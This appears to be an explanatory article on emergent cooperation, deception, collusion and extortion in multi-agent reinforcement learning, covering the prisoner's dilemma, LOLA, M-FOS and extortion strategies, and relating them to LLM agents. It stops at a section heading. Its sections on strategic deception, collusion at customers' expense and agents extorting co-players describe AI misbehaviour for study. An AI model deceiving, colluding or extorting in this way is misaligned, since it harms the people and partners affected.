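# Emergent strategic behaviour in multi-agent reinforcement learning and self-play, and what it tells us about interacting LLM agents

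## Agents that learn by playing, and the games that test them

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn at the same time in a shared environment, each from the rewards that follow its own actions. Researchers use it to train programs that play board games and video games, control teams of robots, trade, or set prices. These programs often learn to cooperate, bluff or collude, although nobody programmed them to. Large language models (LLMs), which produce text and can act through it, now interact with one another in many of the same situations. Much of their behaviour comes from human writing, which includes much advice on how to bargain, bluff and keep promises. It is therefore an open question whether findings about agents that learned by playing also hold for agents that learned from text.

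### Learning from reward

An agent receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, usually a probability for each available action given what the agent has observed. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that brought more reward. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) illustrates this with a Mars rover that has to get back to its base. The short route, down a steep slope, ends half the time at the base (a reward of 10) and half the time at the bottom of a cliff (minus 10), so its average reward is zero. The long route loses a point for each day's drive and carries some risk of getting stuck, but its average reward is higher. The rover can't know this in advance, so it has to try both routes many times. If it settles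 too early on the route that has brought more reward so far, it may never find out which is better.

The agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. One can read γ as a measure of patience or as the probability that the interaction continues after each step. The second reading is more useful when the same players meet repeatedly.

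The mathematics of single-agent learning requires the rules of the environment to stay fixed, and a second learner breaks that requirement. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the usual framework could include other agents only as fixed parts of the environment. He proposed using a model from game theory, the Markov game, which has a set of states and a set of actions for each agent. At every step all the agents act, and the current state and their combined actions determine the probabilities of the next state. Each agent receives its own reward, which also depends on what all of them did. How well a policy does therefore depends on the policies of its co-players, meaning the other agents in the game, whether opponents or partners. Many games also hide part of the state, such as an opponent's cards, and this private information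 makes bluffing possible.

The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game is to have each one run ordinary reinforcement learning on its own reward and treat the others as part of the environment. This is naive multi-agent training, which Albrecht and colleagues call independent learning. Each agent's environment changes as the others learn, so the agents can end up cycling through policies as each adapts to the others' latest ones.

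### What the players want, and what counts as a solution

Games differ in how far the players' interests agree. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a common-interest game, all players receive the same reward. Most situations are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The same environment can be any of these, depending on how rewards are assigned. Albrecht and colleagues use a foraging task in which robots of different skill levels collect items, some of which no robot can collect alone. If every robot earns a point whenever anyone collects an item, the task is a common-interest game. If only the robots that collect an item earn points for it, the task is a mixed-motive game, because each robot has a reason to reach the easy items first but still needs help with the hard ones.

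A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most against given policies of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so that no player can gain by changing its policy alone. The prisoner's dilemma shows how bad an equilibrium can be. Two players choose at the same moment, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. With a common choice of payoffs (the row player's comes first in each cell) the game looks like this:

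| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. Defection is the best response either way, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and both players earn 1 when they could have earned 3. Mixed-motive games like this, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does, are called social dilemmas.

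When the game is repeated, a policy can depend on what happened in earlier rounds. Tit-for-tat, the best-known such policy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's last move. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability γ. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns an expected total of 3/(1 − γ). Steady defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ), which is no better than cooperation once γ reaches one half. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5 and 0 by turns, for a total of 5/(1 − γ²), which is no better than cooperation once γ reaches two thirds. So when γ is at least two thirds, no policy does better against tit-for-tat than steady cooperation, and two players who both use tit-for-tat are in equilibrium.

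Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, no matter how likely another round is. And if both know which round is the last, defecting in it can't be punished later, so neither has a reason to cooperate. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Equilibrium analysis can identify the stable outcomes of a repeated game, but it doesn't determine which one learning agents reach. That depends on how they learn, and naive learners often end up in mutual defection.

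### Self-play, populations and the problem of strangers

In self-play, an agent learns by playing with or against copies or earlier versions of itself. Albrecht and colleagues note that researchers also use the term more loosely, for any training in which all agents run the same learning algorithm, even if each ends up with its own policy. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s, was an early success of the stricter kind, reaching champion level by playing against itself. Self-play provides an opponent that is always available and improves at the same pace as the learner. Because the same policy plays both sides, it can also learn to exploit its own weaknesses. Training in a population extends the idea. Each policy plays against a range of others, often including past versions, so that it can't rely on a strategy that works only against its present self.

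An agent can beat the opponents it is tested on and still lose to one trained to exploit it. Littman trained four agents to play simulated soccer on a four-by-five grid. One learned with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, by playing against another Q-learner. It won 99.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random and 76.3% against a policy Littman had written by hand. He then froze the agent and trained a new challenger specifically to beat it, and the agent won no games against that challenger. Q-learning looks for a single best action in each situation, but in this game, as in rock-paper-scissors, predictable play can be countered, because a defender can block any attack it can predict. Two other agents used a version of the algorithm that prepares for the worst case and can mix its actions at random. They did better against their own challengers, winning 35% and 37.5% of their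 games, though a perfect policy would guarantee an even score.

Exploitability measures the gap that the challenger exposed. It is how much a best-responding opponent could win against a fixed policy beyond the game's equilibrium value. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy has zero exploitability, so it is guaranteed at least the equilibrium value on average against any opponent, including those it has never met. This guarantee doesn't hold when players' interests overlap. Two agents that have learned to pass each other on the left are playing an equilibrium, but either may crash into a stranger that learned to pass on the right. Self-play is therefore a safer way to train agents to beat opponents than to cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

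### Agents built on language models

The agents described so far are game-trained agents, meaning they learned their behaviour by reinforcement learning in the game they play. An LLM agent, by contrast, begins as a neural network trained to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. This stage, called pre-training, sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Later training adjusts the weights using example answers, ratings by people or other models, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The model becomes an agent when someone gives it a goal in a written prompt, a record of the interaction so far, and often tools, which are programs it can call to search the web, run code or send a message. The model's context is everything it receives as input at a given step.

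Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, survey research that treats LLM agents as players in the game-theoretic sense. They note that, unlike older agents, an LLM agent acts through language, so its possible moves are open-ended and it can routinely negotiate or explain itself. A less obvious difference is how payoffs affect the agent. Earning 5 points for defecting changes a game-trained agent's weights, whereas an LLM told in a prompt that defecting earns 5 points only receives a sentence about points. The LLM may well act as if it wanted them, but researchers need to test this rather than assume, as game theory usually does, that a player maximises its payoffs.

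Game-trained agents tend to change their behaviour through updates to their weights, which affect every later game, while LLM agents tend to adapt in context, responding to the record of past play without any change to their weights. For example, an LLM agent might start to defect after a co-player betrays it for ten rounds. If the record of those rounds is deleted, the agent will open the next game as it opened the first. Some agents of each kind can also change in the other way. A game-trained agent with a memory can respond to history without further learning, as tit-for-tat does, and researchers have begun to update the weights of language models by training them in games against copies of themselves.

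### Emergence, cooperation, deception, exploitation

Here, a behaviour is emergent if the designers neither rewarded it directly nor gave instructions to produce it. For example, a poker program rewarded only for winning may learn to bluff by betting heavily on weak hands. This definition is harder to apply to LLM agents. A model that plays tit-for-tat without instruction may have worked out that reciprocity is a good strategy, or it may be reproducing one of the many accounts of tit-for-tat in its training text. The behaviour is emergent in both cases, but the two explanations lead to different predictions about what the model will do in a game that nobody has written about.

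The other key terms can be defined by what agents do and the rewards they earn. An agent cooperates when it acts to make the players jointly better off, even if another action would have earned it more reward in the short run. It exploits a co-player when a weakness in that co-player's policy lets it earn more than it could against a player who responded well. Strategic deception is behaviour that benefits an agent by giving a co-player a false belief. An experimenter can test for it by checking whether the co-player acts as if the falsehood were true, and whether the deceiver would have earned less if the co-player had known the facts.

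That last definition is contested. On a traditional philosophical account, to deceive is to intend that someone believe something false, so a program without intentions can mislead but not deceive. Biologists who study animal signals usually don't require intention. By their definition, a harmless fly with the stripes of a wasp deceives birds, because the false signal benefits the fly and persists for that reason. This behavioural definition can be tested, whereas intention is difficult to establish in simple systems. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* about whether basic trading algorithms can intend to collude. But the behavioural definition does not distinguish a plan to mislead from a fixed habit that happened to be rewarded during training. The difference matters for prediction, since an agent that represents what its co-player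 believes, and acts to change it, could invent new deceptions in new circumstances, whereas a habit may fail outside the game that produced it. LLM agents sometimes write out a plan to mislead before acting on it, which is relevant evidence of intention, though the text need not be a faithful account of what produced the action.

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' objectives and by whether their cooperation is wanted. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to achieve it. In one experiment, two language models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One had learned from examples to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experimenters built in the mismatch,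 so the results illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how common it is. Conflict, defined broadly, is any outcome of a mixed-motive game that could have been better for some player without being worse for another, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Collusion is cooperation that others have reason not to want, as when sellers keep prices high at their customers' expense. The same behaviour can therefore be a success for two firms that learn to reciprocate and a failure for everyone else. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as systems become more capable, while conflict and collusion could get worse.

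Evidence about these behaviours comes in several forms, each with different weaknesses. Mathematical results prove what must happen under stated assumptions, but real learners seldom meet all of them. Experiments with game-trained agents can show that a behaviour arises without instruction, and often why, because researchers can change one condition and retrain the agents. However, the agents train in simple worlds that the researchers built. Laboratory games with LLM agents measure what a particular model does under a particular prompt, and rewording the prompt may change the result. Market data record prices that people actually paid, but economists have to infer what part the software played. Incident reports document behaviour outside the laboratory but usually do not indicate how often it occurs.

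## Theory of agents that learn together, and its tests in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The strongest mathematical results about agents that learn together hold for two-player zero-sum games. The central one is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. It states that every such game with a finite number of actions has a value v. One player has a policy that earns at least v on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a policy that concedes no more than v on average. Both players may have to choose their actions at random. In rock-paper-scissors the value is zero, and a player guarantees it by choosing each action with probability one third. In poker, a policy with this kind of guarantee has to include bluffing. A pair of such policies is an equilibrium. If a game has several equilibria, it doesn't matter which one an agent has found, because its policy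 has the same guarantee in all of them.

The easiest way to see why self-play can find these policies is through regret. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned so far by playing the single best action in every round, against the moves the opponent actually made. Several simple learning rules drive the average regret per round towards zero against any opponent, for instance by gradually shifting probability towards actions that would have done well in the past.

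Suppose two such learners play each other until each has an average regret of at most ε, a small number. Let u be the first player's average payoff, so the second player's is −u. The first player's low regret means that no action would have earned it more than u + ε against the second player's average play, the mix of actions the second player used over the whole history. By the same reasoning, no action by the second player would have held the first below u − ε against the first player's average play. So v lies between u − ε and u + ε, and each player's average play comes within 2ε of guaranteeing it.

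This result covers the average of all past policies, and the current policies may never settle. If one rock-paper-scissors player leans towards rock, the other shifts towards paper, which makes scissors attractive to the first, and the cycle continues. Over a long period each action comes up about a third of the time, but at any moment both players are predictable. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, observed the same failure in matching pennies, a simpler game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both players to show heads half the time. In 50 training runs, no pair of naive learners ended there, and most ended up with nearly deterministic policies that an opponent could easily beat. Because current policies can fail in this way, developers of game-playing programs often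 keep old versions as training opponents or deploy an average of past policies.

### Why the guarantee fails when interests overlap

The two bounds on v meet only because one player's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, each player has its own payoff, and low regret for both players doesn't in general bring their average policies close to a Nash equilibrium.

Regret is also a misleading measure in a repeated game, because it holds the co-player's moves fixed. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who always cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner earns 3 a round. Defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned 5, so the player's regret is 2 per round, even though the partner would have retaliated against actual defection from the second round on. A learner that drives its regret to zero will therefore learn to defect against this partner.

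Learners that reach an equilibrium may still reach a bad one. According to the folk theorems, patient players can sustain almost any outcome of a repeated game that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can secure a payoff of 1 per round by always defecting, so there are infinitely many equilibria besides mutual tit-for-tat and constant defection, and some give one player much more than the other. Most of an agent's payoff therefore depends on which equilibrium its co-player is playing, which it could ignore in a zero-sum game. That equilibrium can also change during training, because the co-player is learning too.

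### How naive learners drift into defection

A short calculation shows which way naive learners move. Suppose that a learner plays the dilemma once, cooperating with probability p while the co-player cooperates with probability q. Its expected payoff is

V = 3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Most modern learning algorithms follow a gradient, which means they change the policy in whichever direction raises the payoff fastest. Here the gradient in p is 3q − 5q − (1 − q) = −(1 + q). This is negative for every q, so the learner always moves towards defection, and moves faster the more its co-player cooperates.

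Suppose both players start by cooperating with probability one half, which earns each of them 2.25, and at every step each changes its probability by a tenth of the gradient of its own payoff. After one step both cooperate with probability 0.35. A player that moved alone would have earned about 2.48, but because both moved, each earns about 1.93. After four steps neither cooperates at all and both earn 1. At every step, each player's change would have raised its own payoff if the other had stayed put.

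Repetition adds a second term to the gradient. Suppose that the co-player cooperates with probability a if the learner cooperated in the previous round, and with probability b if it defected. Cooperating now still costs the learner 1 + q in this round, but it also makes the co-player more likely to cooperate in the next round, by a − b. The co-player's cooperation is worth 3 to a learner who cooperates and 4 to one who defects, or 4 − p on average. With a discount factor γ, the gradient for each round becomes

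−(1 + q) + γ(a − b)(4 − p).

Against tit-for-tat, a − b equals 1. If both players are already cooperating, the expression is −2 + 3γ, which stops being negative when γ reaches two thirds, the threshold at which cooperation becomes a best response to tit-for-tat. Against a co-player that ignores the past, a − b is zero and defection is always better. Between these cases, cooperation is better only if the co-player is responsive enough. With p and q at one half and γ at 0.96, a − b has to exceed about 0.45. Two agents with random starting policies are on average unresponsive, so both usually begin by moving towards defection. Each is learning to defect whatever the other does, so neither gives the other a reason to return to cooperation.

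An early experiment fits this account. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) trained agents with Q-learning. Every learner found the optimal strategy against a fixed tit-for-tat player. They all had difficulty against another Q-learner, because it kept changing and had no built-in policy of encouraging cooperation. The agents that did best remembered more past rounds, stored what they learned in tables rather than neural networks, and explored for longer. Two decades later, Foerster and colleagues gave naive learners exact gradients, which removed any difficulty in estimating the payoffs, and the pairs still ended up close to mutual defection.

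Naive learners tend to defect, but not always. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that Q-learning in self-play can move from constant defection to a cooperative policy known as Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift. A Pavlov player cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. The proof requires starting estimates that are too optimistic about cooperation. As the agent keeps defecting, its estimate for defection falls to the true, low value, until cooperation looks better. In the simplest version of the proof, one table of estimates controls both players and neither explores at random, so they always switch together and the agent never learns what happens when it cooperates alone. Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to learners that explore a little, and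 observed the same result with neural networks.

Their result also depends on the payoffs. Pavlov is stable only if γ exceeds the gain from betraying a cooperator divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that ratio is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, so no discount factor is high enough. Bertrand and colleagues used a milder dilemma in their experiments. Dolgopolov, in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, likewise found that the learning rate and the payoffs determine whether a broad class of Q-learners ends in cooperation or defection. "Naive learners defect" is therefore a fair summary of many experiments, but predicting what a particular pair of learners will do requires looking at the details of the algorithm.

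### Shaping what a co-player learns

A naive learner treats its co-player's policy as fixed. In LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), a method from Foerster and colleagues, each agent takes into account that the other is about to learn. LOLA began the line of research on opponent shaping, which means acting to influence what a co-player learns.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected total payoffs. A naive agent 1 changes θ₁ so as to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead tries to raise the payoff it will receive after agent 2 has taken one learning step:

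V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here ∇₂ is the gradient in θ₂, because agent 2 can change only its own policy, and η is the size of its step. For a small step the expression is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

Agent 1 then takes the gradient of this in θ₁. Foerster and colleagues treat the factor ∇₂V₁ as a constant at this point, which leaves

∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

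The first term is the naive gradient. In the second, ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns, and ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 gains from moving agent 2's policy in each direction. The second term therefore pushes agent 1 toward actions that lead agent 2 to learn behaviour that benefits agent 1.

This doesn't lead to cooperation by itself, as the one-shot dilemma shows. Agent 2's gradient in that game is −(1 + p), so the more agent 1 cooperates, the more agent 2 gains by defecting. The shaping term is −η(4 − p), which pushes agent 1 towards defection even faster than naive learning does. In the repeated game, agent 1 can choose a, its probability of cooperating after agent 2 has cooperated, and b, its probability of cooperating after agent 2 has defected. Raising a and lowering b both make cooperation more profitable for agent 2. The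 shaping term therefore pushes agent 1 towards rewarding cooperation and punishing defection, which amounts to tit-for-tat.

In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of LOLA agents ended up playing in line with tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with about 21% for pairs of naive learners. The LOLA figure fell to 66% when the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled games. An agent also scored higher when it switched from naive learning to LOLA while its co-player remained naive, and the co-player benefited too. In the Coin Game, two agents move around a small grid and collect coins of two colours. An agent earns one point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Naive learners took every coin they could reach. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, or about 60% when they had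 to infer the co-player's policy from its behaviour.

LOLA's weakness is that its formula for Δθ₂ requires agent 1 to know its co-player's payoffs and policy, and assumes that the co-player is a naive learner taking steps of a known size. When two LOLA agents play each other, neither is a naive learner, so the assumption is false for both. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent assumes that it can steer the other without having to adapt in turn.

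Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, found that LOLA agents do badly against each other in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1, but if both go straight, each loses 100. LOLA agents learned to go straight, which works against most learners because they learn to swerve, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −86. Proposed repairs include COLA, which makes each agent's assumption about the other consistent, and a variant that, according to Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) in *LOQA*, blends LOLA with a more stable rule that has convergence guarantees. These methods still use an explicit model of how the co-player learns.

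### Learning to shape from experience

Lu and colleagues dropped that model in M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping), which treats the co-player's whole course of learning as one long game where each step is an entire repeated prisoner's dilemma. At each step, the M-FOS agent observes both players' current policies, chooses its own policy for the next repeated dilemma, and receives its payoff from that dilemma as a reward. The co-player then updates its policy as usual. After 100 steps the co-player starts again from scratch and the long game repeats, so the M-FOS agent can learn by trial and error which sequences of policies lead to the highest total payoff. It doesn't need the formula for the co-player's update because it observes the resulting policy.

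The table gives average payoffs per round. Each player earns −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 0 and the other earns −3.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 | Foerster and colleagues |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 | Foerster and colleagues |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 | Foerster and colleagues |
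| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 | Lu and colleagues |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 | Lu and colleagues |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 | Lu and colleagues |

Against a naive learner, M-FOS earns far more than it would from mutual cooperation, and the learner does worse than if both had always defected. M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat until the learner becomes cooperative, then alternates between exploiting it and giving it just enough reason to keep cooperating. The learner improves only a little at each step, so it never adapts fast enough to stop the exploitation.

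M-FOS's win over LOLA in the table depends on how M-FOS was trained. Lu and colleagues trained it separately with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and with a genetic algorithm, which selects among random variations, and reported the better result for each pairing. Only the version trained with the genetic algorithm exploited LOLA. The version trained with reinforcement learning cooperated with LOLA, and the two agents earned −1.03 and −1.02.

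M-FOS avoids LOLA's assumption that the co-player uses a particular learning rule, but it has demanding requirements of its own. In the matrix games it had direct access to the co-player's policy, though in the Coin Game it had to rely on past play. It also needs many training runs in which the same kind of co-player learns from scratch. These runs are easy to repeat in simulation, but a firm trying to shape a real competitor's software would usually get only one attempt.

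### Extortion

Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against a co-player that always plays a best response to M-FOS's next policy, so that M-FOS couldn't profit from the co-player's slowness. M-FOS still scored higher than the co-player, averaging −0.71. Its policy closely resembled one that Press and Dyson (2012) had derived mathematically in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*.

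Press and Dyson showed that one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can unilaterally fix the relationship between the two players' long-run scores. The player needs to remember only the last round, so its policy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one such policy is (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). The table shows how it works. The "change" column gives the probability that the extorter, the player using this policy, cooperates in the next round minus its move in the last round, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0.

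| Last round (extorter, co-player) | Extorter cooperates next with probability | Change | Extorter's payoff above 1 | Co-player's payoff above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperated, defected | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 | 4 |
| Defected, cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 | −1 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the change is 1/26 of the difference between the extorter's payoff above 1 and three times the co-player's. In the first row, for example, that difference is 2 − 3 × 2 = −4. Over a very long game, the average change has to be zero, because a probability can't keep rising or falling forever. So the extorter's average payoff above 1 is exactly three times the co-player's, whatever the co-player does. Press and Dyson proved the general result with determinants, and also showed that a co-player with a longer memory can't escape it.

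If the co-player always defects, the extorter soon does the same and both earn 1. If the co-player always cooperates, the probabilities in the table imply that both players cooperate in 7/11 of the rounds and the extorter defects in the rest. The extorter then averages 41/11, or about 3.73, and the co-player 21/11, or about 1.91. The co-player therefore nearly doubles its score by always cooperating instead of always defecting, but it can't raise its own score without raising the extorter's by three times as much. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, with a factor of one instead of three, so it guarantees only that the two players score the same.

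A learner that only follows its own payoff gradient is especially easy to extort. Press and Dyson tested this numerically with an extortion factor of 5, letting the co-player improve its policy in small steps. In all ten versions of the learning process they tried, the co-player ended up cooperating fully, with payoffs of 3.94 for the extorter and 1.59 for the co-player. They argued that the only good defence is to recognise that the extorter might change its policy and to refuse to cooperate until it does. The game then becomes a contest over who gives way first, and refusal doesn't work against an extorter that has committed to its policy and no longer responds to the co-player.

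People sometimes cooperate with extortionate strategies. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs with either extortionate or generous policies. When the game was long and the subjects knew they were facing a computer, they learned to cooperate about equally often with both kinds of program, and the extortionate ones earned more.

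Two extorters do badly against each other. If each player's gain above 1 must be three times the other's, both gains must be zero. The players end up in mutual defection and stay there, because neither ever cooperates after a round in which both defected. This makes it surprising that extortion could lead to cooperation.

### From mutual extortion to cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explain how it can be. They distinguish naive learners from learning-aware agents, which, like M-FOS, observe a co-player over many games and can learn how their own behaviour affects what it learns. Their account has three steps, each based on experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma:

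1. A learning-aware agent that trains against naive learners learns to extort them. This happens even if it starts out always defecting, because it can discover that a different policy makes its co-players more cooperative.
2. When two agents that have learned extortion train against each other, both become cooperative. An extortionate policy makes it profitable for whoever faces it to cooperate more, so each agent's policy gives the other a reason to become more cooperative.
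3. When a learning-aware agent trains against a mixture of naive learners and other learning-aware agents, both pressures act on it at once. The naive learners make constant defection unprofitable, while the learning-aware agents make extortion unprofitable, and the result is stable cooperation.

Two extorters with fixed policies stay in mutual defection, but in the second step the policies are still changing. The third step implies that cooperation among the learning-aware agents depended on the presence of naive learners that they could exploit. Without the naive learners, a group of learning-aware agents that began by defecting never stopped defecting, because none of them could observe a co-player learning quickly enough to be influenced.

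The same account explains why LOLA succeeds. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its co-player's actual policy and takes a few learning steps. This simulated learner gives the agent a reason to extort. But after only a few steps it still plays much like the real co-player, which is also trying to extort, so the agent faces both pressures. Meulemans and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of simulated steps, which moves the simulated learner further from the real co-player. Cooperation between LOLA agents broke down, as the account predicts. When they then trained a new naive learner against one of the resulting policies, the policy extorted it. The LOLA agents had failed to cooperate because each was trying to extort the other.

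Meulemans and colleagues also designed a learning algorithm for agents that use neural networks as their policies and must infer from past play what kind of co-player they face. The main difficulty was weighting a move's immediate payoff against its effect on the co-player's learning. A naive learner usually updates its policy on the average of many games played in parallel, so a single move changes what it learns only slightly, but that change affects every later game. An algorithm that gives too much weight to the immediate payoff will miss this effect. With correct weighting, learning-aware agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with one another. With the M-FOS update rule and the same networks, the whole group ended up defecting. M-FOS had cooperated with copies of itself in Lu and colleagues' experiments, but those used exact payoffs and very simple policies.

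### Varied co-players instead of built-in shaping

All of these methods require someone to decide in advance which agents learn quickly and which observe the learning. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed that division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents are sequence models, which are neural networks that take the whole record of the current game as input. The agents learn by ordinary reinforcement learning on their own reward, and the researchers changed only the mix of co-players.

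Each game lasted 100 rounds. In half of its games, a learning agent faced another learning agent. In the other half, it faced a fixed strategy with random probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent had to work out from the moves alone which kind of co-player it faced.

Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. The first, A2C, is a standard method that makes rewarded actions more likely. The second, which they call predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict the next actions, observations and rewards. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours the action with the better predicted outcome. It later retrains the network on the games it has played. In 10 runs with different random seeds, agents of both types learned to cooperate with one another.

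The researchers then removed two ingredients, one at a time. In one version, the agents trained only against other learning agents. In the other, they faced the usual mixture but were told at the start of each game what they were playing against, through either the exact probabilities of a fixed strategy or a label for a learning agent. Both versions ended in mutual defection. The second result is more informative because the mixture of co-players was still there. An agent that knows what it is facing doesn't need to probe its co-player and adapt during the game, and without that adaptation the other learner has nothing to influence. The first result is slightly harder to interpret for the predictive agents, because the researchers also changed their initial training data from games between fixed strategies to sequences of random moves.

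Weis and colleagues tested the explanation one step at a time. They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to identify its co-player within a game and switch to the best response, which is in-context adaptation. They then froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. Finally, they trained two such extorters against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and the weight updates then made the change permanent. The sequence matches the steps that Meulemans and colleagues described, except that in-context adaptation replaces the naive learner. A single agent now plays both roles, because it adapts quickly within each game, which makes it open to influence, and learns slowly across games how to influence others.

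The evidence is strongest for the predictive agents. When Weis and colleagues repeated the last stage with A2C, the two extorters at first moved towards cooperation, but in some of the five runs they later returned to defection. The A2C extorter also seems to have learned a less regular strategy than textbook extortion, perhaps one that worked only against its particular opponent. The agents that cooperated with one another mostly defected against a co-player once they had identified it as a fixed strategy that didn't reciprocate as tit-for-tat does.

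The fixed length of the games raises another doubt, because rational players who know which round is last have no reason to cooperate in it and, by backward induction, none in any earlier round. Weis and colleagues treat 100 rounds as effectively endless because their networks are small. That may well be right for networks with 128 hidden units, but it means the agents could be cooperating partly because they are unable to exploit the ending.

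They suggest that the same process could make foundation models, the large pre-trained networks behind LLM agents, more cooperative, since these models already adapt in context and have trained on very varied material. Their experiment doesn't test this. Other researchers have begun to train language models with shaping methods such as Advantage Alignment, which descends from LOLA, and ShapeLLM, which is closer to M-FOS. The frozen agent in the middle stage may be a more immediate comparison, because an LLM agent that adapts during a conversation with fixed weights is in a similar position. A co-player that could train against such an LLM agent for long enough might learn to extort it.

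### What two players and two moves leave out

These experiments let each agent see exactly what the other did. If moves sometimes go wrong, tit-for-tat becomes a poor way to cooperate. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, which lowers their average payoff from 3 to 2.5. A second accident can leave them in mutual defection until a third one ends it. With rare random errors in an endless game, they spend equal time in all four outcomes and average 2.25, the same as they would earn by tossing coins. More forgiving policies recover better but are easier to exploit.

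With only two players, retaliation also falls on the player who defected. In a group that shares a fishery or a clean river, an agent that stops contributing to punish a free-rider harms everyone else too, and the others may mistake the punishment for more free-riding. The results about pairs don't show that learners would solve this problem. The dilemma's symmetry also makes mutual cooperation the obvious fair outcome, whereas two firms that would both gain from a deal may agree that they should cooperate and still fail to settle on terms.

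A strategy's success also depends on who else is playing. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, 2024) ran thousands of tournaments among 195 strategies and found none that did well in all conditions. Weis and colleagues drew their fixed strategies uniformly at random, which gives a wide mix of co-players, but probably not the mix an agent would meet in a market.

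Finally, cooperation in a matrix game is a ready-made move. In other settings, an agent has to discover which long sequences of actions help others and recognise them when a co-player carries them out. Meulemans and colleagues took a step towards such settings with a two-player game in which agents harvest apples and can clean a river so that more apples grow. Their learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly than agents trained by earlier methods. But naive learners that started from scratch learned the game too slowly to serve as co-players, so the researchers had to set them up differently.

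## Experiments on cooperation in simulated worlds

Researchers have also studied game-trained agents in small video-game worlds, where cooperating takes more than one move. Most of these agents move around a two-dimensional grid and see only the part near them. Unless noted otherwise, each has its own neural network and learns naively, from its own reward.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

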